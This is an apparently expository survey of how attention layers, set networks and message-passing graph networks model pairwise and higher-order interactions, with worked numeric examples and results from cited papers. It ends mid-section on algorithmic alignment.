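The table XᵀX has one row and one column for each entry of the element vectors, so its size does not depend on the number of elements in the set. Each cell holds a second moment, which is the product of two entries summed over the elements.

Let the vector (1, x) represent each element x of the earlier set {1, 4, 6}. The second moments are the count, the sum and the sum of squares, or 3, 11 and 53. A sum-pooling network computes the sum of squared differences from these same three numbers. Now let the score of x and y be y − x and the value of y be y.

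| Element | Product with 1 | Product with 4 | Product with 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | −5 | −8 | 0 | −13 |

The outputs add up to 38, the sum of squared differences over the three pairs. The regrouped calculation pools the elements into their sum, 11, and the sum of their squares, 53, then computes 53 − 11x for each x. This gives the same outputs, 42, 9 and −13, without comparing any two elements.

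Linear attention can be computed in two orders with the same weights and outputs. One order scores every pair of elements, while the other pools a wide vector of second moments over the set and combines the result with each element. Whether such a network has a pair operation therefore depends on which order is used to describe it. The second order takes less computation for large sets. With 1,000 elements of 64 entries each, the score table takes about 64 million multiplications and the second moments take about 4 million.

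Softmax attention has no exact regrouping of this kind for arbitrary real numbers, because e^(xy) has no finite rank, but an approximate one may still be short. In the example with scores xy ÷ 10, the first ten terms of the exponential's power series are accurate to within 0.5 per cent, so eleven pooled numbers, the sums of the elements' powers from 0 to 10, are enough to reproduce the outputs to that accuracy. Practical versions of linear attention apply a chosen function φ to queries and keys and use φ(q) · φ(k) as the weight. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) groups models that use this weight with others that encode two inputs separately and then multiply the results.

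### Learning how entities affect each other

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, studied which pairwise functions one layer of linear attention can represent and learn. Their elements come from a finite list of entities, such as the positions on a grid or the variants of a gene. The target for element i is

y_i = sum over j of f(x_i, x_j) × w(x_j)

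where f measures how strongly x_j affects x_i, and w determines what form the effect takes.

An embedding dimension d equal to the number of entities is enough to represent every such target f exactly. If each entity has its own coordinate (one-hot encoding), C can be the table of f. No smaller dimension works for every f, because the score table has rank at most d, while the table of the function that is 1 for identical entities and 0 otherwise has rank equal to the number of entities.

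The second half of the theorem covers all functions f at once. A particular f of rank r needs at most 2r dimensions, plus one for each number in the output, because the embedding only has to hold the two factors of f and the values w. Most language models could not use one dimension per entity. In a test on text, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens (pieces of text).

Their main example has round agents of radius R on a grid wrapped around a cylinder. All agents move right, and each receives a penalty of −1 for every other agent it collides with. Two agents collide if their positions around the cylinder differ by at most 2R, so the total penalty depends only on those positions. In the matching linear attention, the matrix C has a 1 for each pair of positions within 2R of each other and a 0 elsewhere, and every value is −1.

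Suppose there are eight positions around the cylinder, numbered 0 to 7, and agents collide if they are at most one position apart. The agents are at 0, 1, 4 and 7.

| Agent at | Scores with agents at 0, 1, 4, 7 | Attention output | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −2 | −1 |

Each agent also counts itself, so the output is always one too low, and adding a constant corrects this. In the regrouped calculation, the pooled vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) gives the number of agents at each position. Each agent adds up the three entries around its own. The same C works for any number of agents, because extra agents change only the counts.

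Ustaomeroglu and Qu also proved that training finds a solution. They analysed gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for noiseless targets with a single output number. The score weights start at zero and the values start positive. The training data must also be varied enough. Within the training examples that contain any given entity, every entity has a list of counts, which records how often it occurs in each example. No entity's list may be a weighted sum of the others' lists. Baskets that always contain bread and butter in equal numbers break this rule. Under these conditions the training error goes to zero, and a network with zero training error is also exact on new examples and on sets of other sizes.

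The experiments agreed with the theory. With 360 positions and 100,000 training examples of 20 agents each, the test error was around 10⁻⁷. It stayed negligible for sets of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 40 agents. If the positions were uniformly random, each would have occurred in about 5,400 examples, far more than the minimum of 360 that the condition requires.

The learned weights did not always resemble the constructed ones, because different weights can produce the same output. For instance, doubling C and halving W leaves the output unchanged, so training cannot determine either of them alone. When the positions were encoded as sines and cosines, the learned matrices had no obvious meaning, but after a transformation that removes this freedom, they matched the constructed ones with a mean squared difference of about 10⁻⁴. This is one reason to be cautious when inferring interactions from attention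 weights.

To show that attention is efficient, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared it with a linear fully connected network, which has no activation functions. For 20 agents and 360 positions, C has about 130,000 weights, while their lower bound for the linear network is on the order of 52 million. The comparison is not very informative, because a linear network that receives one-hot vectors is additive and cannot represent any pairwise effect, however large the network is. The proof gets its bound by assuming that the network computes the term for every pair of positions separately, and it gives no bound for fully connected networks with ReLU. Attention does save weights by sharing them across elements, but pair networks and sum-pooling networks do this too.

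Zucker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models*, allowed noise in the outputs. Their target for element i is the average over j of φ(x_iᵀ A x_j), with both the function φ and the matrix A unknown. If φ has no sudden jumps, the squared error of the best estimate falls with the number of examples M roughly as M^(−2/3), so eight times the data cuts it to a quarter. This rate does not depend on the size of the set or the number of coordinates, but it requires the rank of A times the number of coordinates to be at most about (M / log M)^(1/3), which is about 42 for a million examples. The result applies to the estimate with the lowest training error, which gradient descent may not find.

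### Matching pairs with three dimensions

Softmax can greatly reduce the dimension that attention needs. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied a task called Match2, which takes a list of N whole numbers and outputs 1 for each number x if the list contains a y such that x + y is divisible by M. Written as a table over x and y, this condition has rank M, so linear attention would need M dimensions to compute it exactly, while one softmax head needs only three.

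The construction gives each pair of numbers x and y the score c × cos(2π(x + y)/M), where c is a large constant. The score is highest when x + y is divisible by M. Since cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, a dot product of vectors with two coordinates can compute it. A third coordinate can hold the score of a blank token, an extra element that receives the weight when no number gives a sum divisible by M. Take M = 10, c = 100 and the numbers 3, 7 and 4, and give the blank token a score of 90. The number 3 has a score of 100 with 7, so more than 99.9 per cent of its weight goes to 7. The best score for 4 is about 81, also with 7, so more than 99.9 per cent of its weight goes to the blank token. The exponential turns a score table of rank three into a table of weights close to 0 or 1, which can have a much higher rank.

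Other pairwise tasks require a larger dimension. In sparse averaging, each of N elements contains a vector and a list of q positions, and its output is the average of the vectors at those positions. Sanford and colleagues proved that one head can approximate this if its dimension is on the order of q × log N, and that it fails if the dimension times the number of bits per entry is below a constant times q. A fully connected network needs a first layer with width proportional to N, and a recurrent network needs about N bits of memory. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) studied a variant whose target depends on the squared lengths of the q vectors, for which an attention layer needs a number of heads proportional to q.

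### Triples and other limits of one layer

Match3 asks whether x and two other numbers in the list have a sum divisible by M. Sanford and colleagues proved that one attention layer cannot compute it if

(dimension) × (bits per entry) × (number of heads) ≤ constant × N ÷ log log N

even with encoders and decoders of unlimited size applied to each element.

The proof uses the fact that each attention head computes a ratio of two sums. Suppose x is fixed and two people each hold half of the other numbers. For every head, one person can add up their half of both sums and send the result to the other, who completes the calculation. The message grows with the number of heads, the dimension and the precision, but not with N. But checking whether x forms a triple with one number from each person can require a message of about N bits. The limit resembles that of sum pooling on pairs, because once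 the query is fixed, attention pools the other elements one at a time and the decoder has to compute how they relate to each other.

Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that even with unlimited precision, the number of heads, the dimension or the size of the decoder must grow as some power of N. Their theorem restricts the decoder's size, which Sanford and colleagues left free. It also covers function composition, a task two layers can solve, in which the network receives tables of two functions g and h and must return h(g(x)).

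Sanford and colleagues conjectured that Match3 is also hard for any number of standard layers. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) extends the one-layer bound to groups of any size but still treats the multi-layer case as a conjecture. Two layers can easily handle the restricted inputs used in the original proof. Two layers with dimension three can also solve a version in which the two other numbers are neighbours in the list. The first layer adds up neighbours, and the second solves Match2 with the sums. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models use similar clues to link a subject, a verb and an object. Attention that scores three elements at once, such as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's HyperAttention, also avoids the limit but requires more computation.

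*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) tested trained networks of about 1,000 weights each on Match3 with 16 numbers and M = 64. Standard attention remained less accurate than two methods that process all triples, even with more data and layers. This is consistent with the conjecture, but small networks may also fail because of problems in training.

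One layer can also fail on pairs if the answer combines all of them. The task in *InfoFlow* (2026) is to find the smallest value of 2(1 + x · y) over all pairs of points. Under certain restrictions on the encoder, this is hard for one layer but easy for two layers with one head each. The first layer can find the best partner for each point, and the second can compare the results.

A single attention head cannot compute even XOR if its only decoder is a weighted sum. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) considers an attention layer that reads the answer from the sign of the output at a fixed query. With one head, the output is a ratio with a positive denominator, so its sign is the sign of the numerator f. Because f is a sum of terms that each depend on one bit, f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but XOR requires the two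 sides to have opposite signs. With two heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator gives products of two sums, which can contain pairwise interactions but no three-way ones.

Two heads are enough to compute XOR. In the heads below, c is the number of ones among the two bits, and a negative total means an output of 1.

| Number of ones, c | Head 1: (c + 4.75) ÷ (c + 1) | Head 2: −8.75 ÷ (c + 2) | Total | XOR |
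|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | −4.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −2.188 | 0.063 | 0 |

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that parity, which is XOR extended to k bits, takes exactly k heads, whatever the dimension and precision. A decoder with a hidden layer changes this, since it can compute the XOR of two bits from their average. But Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) showed in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no fixed one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length, even with a decoder, so the minimum is two layers.

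### The Set Transformer

*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee et al., 2018) introduced a network for sets built entirely from attention. The final version, published in 2019, added comparisons with sum pooling. In the encoder, the elements attend to each other. For pooling, a few learned vectors called seeds serve as queries, and the elements provide the keys and values. Because the seeds are fixed, pooling does not compare elements with each other. The experiments tested attention in the encoder and in pooling separately, so they show which gains came from comparing elements.

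In the first task, the networks had to return the largest of a set of numbers. In the character-counting task, they had to say how many different handwritten characters appeared in a set of six to ten images. The test characters did not appear in training. In the clustering tasks, the networks received 100 to 500 points from four groups and had to describe the groups. One version used artificial points on a plane and was scored by the average log-likelihood per point, where higher is better and the true groups score −1.47. The other used images from four classes and was scored from about 0 for random groups to 1 for perfect ones.

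| Encoder | Pooling | Maximum (mean error) | Unique characters (accuracy) | Clusters of points | Clusters of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each element separately | average | 2.13 | 0.44 | −2.00 | 0.56 |
| each element separately | attention | not tested | 0.46 | −1.67 | 0.76 |
| attention | average | not tested | 0.57 | −1.68 | 0.58 |
| attention | attention | 0.21 | 0.60 | −1.51 | 0.90 |

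When the task was to predict the maximum of a set, sum pooling had an error of 1.90, while max pooling had an error of 0.14 and beat the Set Transformer. This task requires the right pooling function but no comparison between elements.

For counting unique characters, attention in the encoder helped most, raising accuracy by 13 points with average pooling. Attention in the pooling step alone added 2 points. To count, the network must work out which images show the same character. If it had seen the test characters in training, it could have learned a code for each one and pooled the codes, but they were new. Comparing two images directly probably carries over to new characters more easily.

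Image clustering shows a different pattern. Attention pooling without comparing elements raised the score from 0.56 to 0.76, while attention in the encoder without attention pooling raised it only to 0.58. Lee and colleagues concluded that pooling contributed more here. Their network has one seed for each group, and the four pooled vectors attend to each other in the decoder so that no two describe the same group. Using attention in both the encoder and the pooling raised the score to 0.90, so comparing elements still helped once the pooling was good.

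Attention among n elements requires n² scores. Lee and colleagues reduced this number with m learned vectors called inducing points. The inducing points first attend to the whole set, and the elements then attend to the m results. Each element is thus compared with summaries of the set instead of directly with other elements, as in the regrouped form of linear attention. With 16 inducing points, the clustering scores were −1.50 and 0.92, slightly better than with full attention. On the unique-characters task, even a single inducing point, together with attention pooling, did better than both networks that encoded the elements separately.

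The advantage of attention disappeared on large sets. In object recognition from point clouds of 100 points, inducing-point attention with attention pooling was the most accurate, at 85 per cent against 80 for plain average pooling. With 5,000 points, the same model reached 88 per cent, plain average pooling reached 89, and inducing-point attention with average pooling reached 90. Lee and colleagues suggest that large clouds contain enough information to recognise the object without modelling complex interactions between points.

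In *Graph Set Transformer*, Escrig Molina, Chen and Probst (2026) compared Deep Sets with the Set Transformer on sets of small random graphs. The task was to mark every node exactly K edges away from the nearest anchor, where the anchors are the nodes with the most edges in the whole set. All the networks first processed each graph separately. For K = 2, the average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.85 when a Deep Sets module then combined the graphs and 0.88 with a Set Transformer, which had nearly twice as many weights. A third network reached 0.97 with about as many weights as the Deep Sets version. It used attention between the graphs in every layer and passed the result back to the nodes, which could then use it when exchanging information along the edges.

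## Interactions between the nodes of a graph

An attention step scores every pair of elements. A message-passing step covers only the pairs that share an edge, so whether two distant nodes can interact depends on the graph and on the number of steps, or rounds. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes at least eight earlier networks with one formula. In each round, every node v computes

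message to v = sum of M(h_v, h_w, e_vw) over all neighbours w of v

new h_v = U(h_v, message to v)

where h_v is the node's current vector and e_vw describes the edge, for example the type of a chemical bond. M and U are learned functions. If the task has one answer for the whole graph, a pooling step combines the node vectors after the last round.

The message function M takes two nodes as input, so it operates on pairs. In several common networks, however, the message depends only on the neighbour, and the node's own vector is combined with it in the update function U or in the sum. GCN takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, and GIN sums the neighbours and applies a fully connected network. GAT uses attention to weight the neighbours.

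### Two rounds on a path

Five nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C–D–E, and each holds one number. A and E start at 1 and the others at 0. In each round, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own and squares the sum.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After one round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

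If only one of A and E starts at 1, the total is 2 after one round and 9 after two. The mixed difference of A and E is therefore 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 after one round and 20 − 9 − 9 + 0 = 2 after two. The interaction arises at C, the first node to receive information from both A and E.

Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues (2023) point out in *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* that when the output is a weighted sum of the pooled numbers, two nodes r edges apart cannot interact in fewer than r/2 rounds. An output at a single node needs more rounds: if E is four edges from A, A's own number depends on E only after four. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, call a shortage of rounds under-reaching. A decoder with a hidden layer can still make distant nodes interact after pooling, but it has to do so without using the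 edges, as the decoder of a sum-pooling network does.

If every pair of nodes shares an edge, one round of message passing is enough for each node to receive information from every other node. If the update function U returns only the summed messages and the pooling step adds up the nodes, the pooled vector is the sum of the message function M over all ordered pairs, which is what a pair network computes.

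### Separation rank

To measure how strongly a network can model interactions between two parts of a graph, Razin, Verbin and Cohen (2022), in *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices*, used separation rank. Split the nodes into a group I and the rest. The separation rank of a function f for this split is the smallest number R for which

f = g₁(I) × k₁(rest) + … + g_R(I) × k_R(rest)

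where each g depends only on the nodes in I and each k only on the others. With one element on each side, this is the rank of a pair function.

A separation rank of 1 means that a function has no interaction on a multiplicative scale, but it can still have one on an additive scale. For example, x × y has rank 1, but its mixed difference is not zero. The sum x + y has no additive interaction, but its rank is 2 because it equals x × 1 + 1 × y. A function with a rank of 3 or more is neither a product nor a sum of one part from each side of the split, so it has an interaction on both scales.

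### Counting walks from the boundary

Razin and colleagues proved how large the separation rank of a message-passing network can be. The boundary of a split consists of all nodes with an edge to the other side. A walk is a sequence of steps along edges, which may return to nodes it has already visited. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, so a walk may stay where it is. For a network with L rounds and vectors of D numbers, and one output for the whole graph,

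log(separation rank) ≤ log D × (4 × number of walks of length L − 1 from the boundary + 1)

For an output at a single node, only the walks that end at that node count.

The proof unrolls the network into a tree whose leaves are copies of the input nodes. Cutting the right connections in this tree separates all copies of nodes in I from all copies of the other nodes. Each connection carries a vector of D numbers, so each cut multiplies the largest possible rank by at most D. The number of cuts needed grows with the number of walks from the boundary, because each of these walks carries already combined information to the output.

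Depth therefore matters much more than width. For example, a graph could have two groups of 16 nodes, with an edge between every two nodes in the same group and a single edge joining the groups. If the split separates the groups, its boundary is the two nodes on the joining edge. With three rounds, 548 walks of length two start at these nodes. Squaring the width doubles the bound on the logarithm of the rank, while a fourth round multiplies the number of walks by about 16. The number of walks also depends on the split. If each side holds half of both groups, all 32 nodes are on the boundary, and there are 8,258 walks.

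The theorem covers networks that combine neighbours by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, which is uncommon in practice. Razin and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks on this graph. Each input contained two small pictures of clothes, cut into patches with one patch per node, and the network had to decide whether they showed the same type of clothing. In one dataset, each group of nodes held one picture, while in the other each group held half of each picture, so many more walks crossed between the pictures. All networks had three rounds and a width of 16. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

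| Network | Training, few walks | Training, many walks | Test, few walks | Test, many walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4 | 81.4 | 52.7 | 66.2 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 88.5 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
| GIN | 83.2 | 94.2 | 53.7 | 64.8 |

Every network did better with more walks, although GAT gained only 2.5 points on test data. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the theorem does not strictly predict the gap. Razin and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the rank, which holds for almost all weights and comes close to the upper bound when the vectors are wide. At a width of 16, the logarithm of the lower bound is at most 15 for either split, while the logarithm of the upper bound for the split with few walks is about 6,000, so the proven ranges for the two splits overlap.

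They also used the number of walks to decide which edges to delete when a graph is too large to process quickly. Their method repeatedly deletes the edge whose removal reduces the walk counts the least, and it kept accuracy higher than other ways of deleting edges did.

### Over-squashing

More rounds let more distant nodes interact, but each node's vector then has to hold more information. In a binary tree, where every node has two children, the root receives information from 32 leaves after five rounds and from 1,024 after ten, while its vector keeps the same length. Alon and Yahav called this over-squashing.

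They tested it with a matching task on such trees. Every leaf has a letter and some number of extra neighbours, and the root has to output the letter of the leaf that has the same number of extra neighbours as the root. The letters and numbers change from one example to the next, so the network cannot learn in advance which leaf matters. GCN and GIN fitted the training data perfectly only up to depth three, and GCN's training accuracy fell to 70 per cent at depth four. GAT still fitted it perfectly at depth four, but no network did at depth five. Alon and Yahav attribute GAT's extra level to its attention. In the last round, the root can give no weight to the child whose half of the tree does not contain the answer, so one vector has to hold information about only half of the leaves.

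In a second test, they connected all pairs of nodes in the last round of existing networks, without adding weights or tuning anything. On QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules, this lowered the average error on 13 chemical properties by 40 to 47 per cent for three types of network. But connecting all nodes also removes any under-reaching, so the improvement does not show which of the two problems had limited the original networks.

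### Interaction as a mixed derivative

Di Giovanni and colleagues connected over-squashing to interactions between individual nodes. They define the mixing of nodes u and v as the largest absolute value, over all inputs, of the second derivative

∂²(output) / ∂x_u ∂x_v

The mixed derivative is the mixed difference for very small changes in x_u and x_v, divided by the product of the two changes. If A and E on the five-node path start with the numbers x and y instead of 1, the total after two rounds contains the term 2x²y², so the mixed derivative is 8xy. After one round it is zero. Di Giovanni and colleagues define the over-squashing of a pair of nodes as 1 divided by the pair's mixing, so over-squashing is infinite when the two nodes cannot interact.

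They proved an upper bound on the mixing that depends on the size of the weights, the number of rounds and the graph. With the fewest rounds that allow any interaction, the weights have to be large to make up for each node averaging over its neighbours. If the weights stay small, the network needs more rounds, and for tasks with strong enough mixing, the number of rounds grows with the commute time. This is the average number of steps a random walk takes from u to v and back.

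Commute time can differ greatly between pairs of nodes that are equally far apart. In the graph with two groups of 16 nodes, two nodes in the same group share an edge and have a commute time of about 60. The two nodes that connect the groups also share an edge, but their commute time is 482, because a random walk that has crossed usually spends a long time in the other group before returning. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and an output that is a weighted sum of the pooled numbers.

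They took 12,000 molecule graphs from the ZINC database and set all node values to zero except two, x and y, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The target was tanh(x + y), a smooth S-shaped function of the sum. They controlled the difficulty by choosing node pairs with a higher or lower commute time. With 11 rounds, enough for every pair to interact, the errors of all four networks increased with the commute time on both the training and the test data. When the commute time was fixed at a high value, the networks did best with 16 or 32 rounds, although no pair was more than 14 edges apart and seven rounds would have been enough to connect them.

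They then changed the target to e^(x+y), which has stronger mixing. The table gives the average error relative to the size of the target.

| Target | Range of x and y | Mixing | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x + y) | 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| e^(x+y) | 0 to 1 | 7.4 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| e^(x+y) | 0 to 1.5 | 20.1 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.014 |

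A small fully connected network that received x and y directly had an error of about 0.0004 on all three targets, so the exponential is no harder to compute in itself. The difference must come from bringing the two values together across the graph.

### Bottlenecks over short distances

Mishayev, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Range Oversquashing*, argue that the term "oversquashing" covers two separate problems. A network that carries one label around a ring needs more rounds as the ring gets longer, but not wider vectors. This task is hard because of vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many rounds. The other problem, a bottleneck, can arise after only two rounds.

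In one example, n source nodes, each with a number and a label, all connect to one central node, which also connects to n target nodes. Each target also has a number and must output the label of the source with the same number. Two rounds of message passing are enough, but the central node has to pass on the whole assignment of labels to numbers, and there are n! possible assignments. If each entry of a vector has b bits, the central node's vectors over all rounds must have at least n/(2b) × log₂(n/2) entries in total.

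For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers, this bound is only about 21 entries. Mishayev and colleagues trained networks with widths of 256 and 1,024, and the accuracy of message passing still fell as n grew, so lack of room in the vector cannot be the main reason. They suspect that the problem is encoding a large set as one vector without distorting it, a difficulty that sum-pooling networks share. GAT reached 90 per cent accuracy for 200 sources, but only with wide vectors and long training. A Set Transformer, which ignored the edges and compared all nodes, was always 100 per cent accurate. Adding more central nodes did not help GCN, because they all receive the same messages and so hold identical vectors.

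Researchers disagree about how much over-squashing matters on real data. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) estimated it from how quickly one node's influence on another decays. By this measure, it was substantial in most datasets where the task is to label whole graphs, and minimal in most where the task is to label individual nodes. Changing the edges reduced it in all but one of the whole-graph datasets. However, *Position* (2026) found that such changes did not consistently improve accuracy, and questions whether over-squashing is relevant in practice. Both findings can be correct, because reducing over-squashing may not improve accuracy on a task that does not depend on interactions between distant nodes.

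### Predicting a link from two node vectors

A common way to predict whether two nodes should share an edge is to run message passing once and apply a function to the two nodes' final vectors. This function operates on the pair, but the vectors may no longer contain the information about the nodes' relation that it needs.

In a ring of six nodes that all start with the same vector, every node has two identical neighbours, so all the nodes still have equal vectors after any number of rounds. The final function therefore receives the same input for two adjacent nodes as for two nodes on opposite sides, and its prediction is the same for both pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) proved in *Labeling Trick* that improving the node vectors cannot solve this problem in general. Nodes with symmetric positions in a graph should have equal vectors, and the ring's nodes are symmetric. The two pairs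 differ in how their nodes lie relative to each other, and a vector computed for one node without regard to the other cannot contain that information.

Zhang and colleagues make the vectors different by marking the two nodes in question before message passing starts, with a 1 for each and a 0 for all others. Giving each node its own identifier would also make the vectors different, but the network would then treat identical situations differently and generalise less well. Suppose each node on the ring starts with its mark and adds its neighbours' numbers to its own in every round, without squaring. The table gives the number at either marked node.

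| Marked pair | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjacent | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| two edges apart | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| opposite | 1 | 1 | 3 |

After one round, only the adjacent pair stands out. In the second round, the node between the two marked nodes in the middle row sends back what it received from both, so the number reflects their common neighbour. The number of common neighbours is commonly used to predict friendships, and node vectors computed separately can miss it.

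Zhang and colleagues proved that with such marks, two pairs get the same final vector exactly when a symmetry of the graph maps one pair to the other. The proof assumes a message-passing network that can distinguish all nodes that are not symmetric, which ordinary networks cannot always do. But they proved that marking helps ordinary networks distinguish many pairs in every graph whose nodes have few neighbours. *Improving Graph Neural Networks on Multi-node Tasks with the Labeling Trick* (2023) extends the method to groups of more than two nodes. However, marking requires a separate run of the network for every pair, so the ring needs 15 runs instead of one.

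The comparison covers four large graphs. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better. Both methods that mark the pair label each node by its distance from the two ends of the possible link. SEAL also pools the vectors of the surrounding nodes.

| Method | Marks the pair | Proteins | Co-authors | Drugs | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting common neighbours | no | 27.6 | 61.4 | 17.7 | 51.5 |
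| GCN | no | 18.7 | 47.1 | 37.1 | 84.7 |
| GCN with distance labels | yes | 45.2 | 64.4 | 22.8 | 81.3 |
| SEAL | yes | 48.8 | 64.7 | 30.6 | 87.7 |

On the protein and co-author graphs, plain GCN scored lower than counting common neighbours, but adding the labels raised its score well above that baseline. Adding the labels lowered GCN's score on the drug and citation graphs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drug graph, where a node has 500 neighbours on average, is too dense for a practical network to find useful patterns around a pair.

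### What pooling removes

In *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*, Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine pooling methods on 16 graph properties, using the same message-passing design each time. One property, connex, holds if every two nodes share an edge in at least one direction. Most methods did well across the properties when the graphs lacking a property were random. When those graphs were only one or two edges away from having the property, all nine methods stayed near 50 per cent accuracy on connex, which is chance. Since all nine failed, the node vectors may already lack the necessary information before pooling.

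Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026) proved in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* that any linear permutation-invariant pooling, such as a sum or mean, depends only on the average of the node vectors. Suppose the final numbers around a ring of six nodes are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 in one case and 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 in another. Both add up to 3, so sum pooling cannot distinguish whether the ones are next to each other, even though the node vectors and edges together still contain this information.

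Their replacement uses the symmetries of the graph to split the node vectors into separate patterns and measures the size of each. One pattern on the ring alternates between plus and minus, and its squared size is 1.5 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. Another round of message passing before the sum can also distinguish the two cases. If each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own and squares the result, the totals are 15 and 19. Pooling therefore loses the arrangement only if the network has not already encoded it in the node vectors.

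Talhi and colleagues tested their method on 36 pairs of different graphs that message passing cannot tell apart when all nodes start with the same features, such as a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles. With untrained networks, standard pooling gave almost identical results for the two graphs in every pair, while the new method separated 33 pairs. The two graphs in each pair already have the same node vectors before pooling, so this test does not show that pooling loses information. The new method succeeds because it uses the graph again.

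On real molecules, the new pooling improved results on one task and worsened them on another. In predicting which molecules act against HIV, it raised the score from 0.71 to 0.78, and to 0.79 when combined with a sum (1 is perfect). In predicting a chemical property of the ZINC molecules, it increased the average error from 0.38 to 0.61. Talhi and colleagues attribute the larger error to the importance of local chemistry in that task, because a sum over the atoms already captures local chemistry well.

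## How much data and training pairwise tasks need

Xu and colleagues proved that graph networks in which every two nodes share an edge can approximate every set function that sum-pooling networks can, because the message function can ignore one of its two inputs. They also showed that a large enough fully connected network can reproduce any graph network. But the three types of network reach very different test accuracies when trained on the same examples.

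### Algorithmic alignment

Xu and colleagues explain these differences by comparing the structure of a network with the steps of an algorithm that solves the task. Their main example is finding the cheapest route from a starting point. The Bellman–Ford algorithm stores the lowest cost found so far for each place and repeats one update:

new cost of u = smallest value of (cost of v + cost of the step from v to u) over all places v

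A round of message passing has the same form as a step of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, since both apply a function to pairs of nodes and combine the results at each node. The graph network therefore only has to learn one update, an addition followed by a minimum. A fully connected network has to learn the whole calculation, with separate weights for each place the update is applied and each time it is repeated.

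They call this match between network and algorithm algorithmic alignment, and they define it through sample complexity. The modules of a network are the small fully connected networks inside it, such as an encoder or a decoder. Suppose that the whole network computes the target g whenever its n modules compute the functions f₁, …, f_n. Let C(f_i) be the number of examples that module i needs to learn f_i. The network then aligns with g at the value M if

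n × (largest C(f_i)) ≤ M

A small M means every module has an easy step to learn. Finding the choice of steps with the smallest M is hard in general, but any choice with a reasonably small M gives a useful bound.

To estimate C, they use a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the target is a sum of terms α(β · x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, the number of examples needed is at most on the order of

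(sum of p × |α| × ‖β‖^p over the terms + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

where ‖β‖ is the length of the vector β, ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed probability of failure. The function (x − y)² is a single term with β = (1, −1) and p = 2, which contributes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. A graph network that adds up the squared differences over all pairs only has to learn this one term. A fully connected network that receives 25 elements as one list has to learn a term for each of the 600 ordered pairs, which contributes 2,400.

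Both numbers are upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove that a network needs more examples. The example also does not distinguish graph networks from sum pooling. The sum of squared differences depends only on the count, the sum and the sum of squares, so a sum-pooling encoder only has to learn to square its input, and the decoder's step is also easy.

The main theorem states that a network that aligns with g at the value M can learn g from M examples, with an error and a failure probability that are larger by constant factors. It makes three assumptions:

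- The modules learn one after another, and each receives the correct outputs for its own step as labels.
- Small changes in the training inputs change the learned function only slightly.
- The learned functions change gradually with their inputs.

The last two assumptions keep one module's errors from growing out of control in the next. The first assumption is unrealistic, because training data normally contain only the final answer. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues trained whole networks from final answers, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

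### Four tasks

Every model fitted its training set perfectly. In the first task, the network had to return the difference between the highest and lowest values in a set of 25 treasures, each with a location, a colour and a value from 0 to 100. With 50,000 training examples, the fully connected network got 9 per cent of test examples right and the sum-pooling network 96 per cent. When the treasures were sorted by value, the fully connected network got all of them right, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last.

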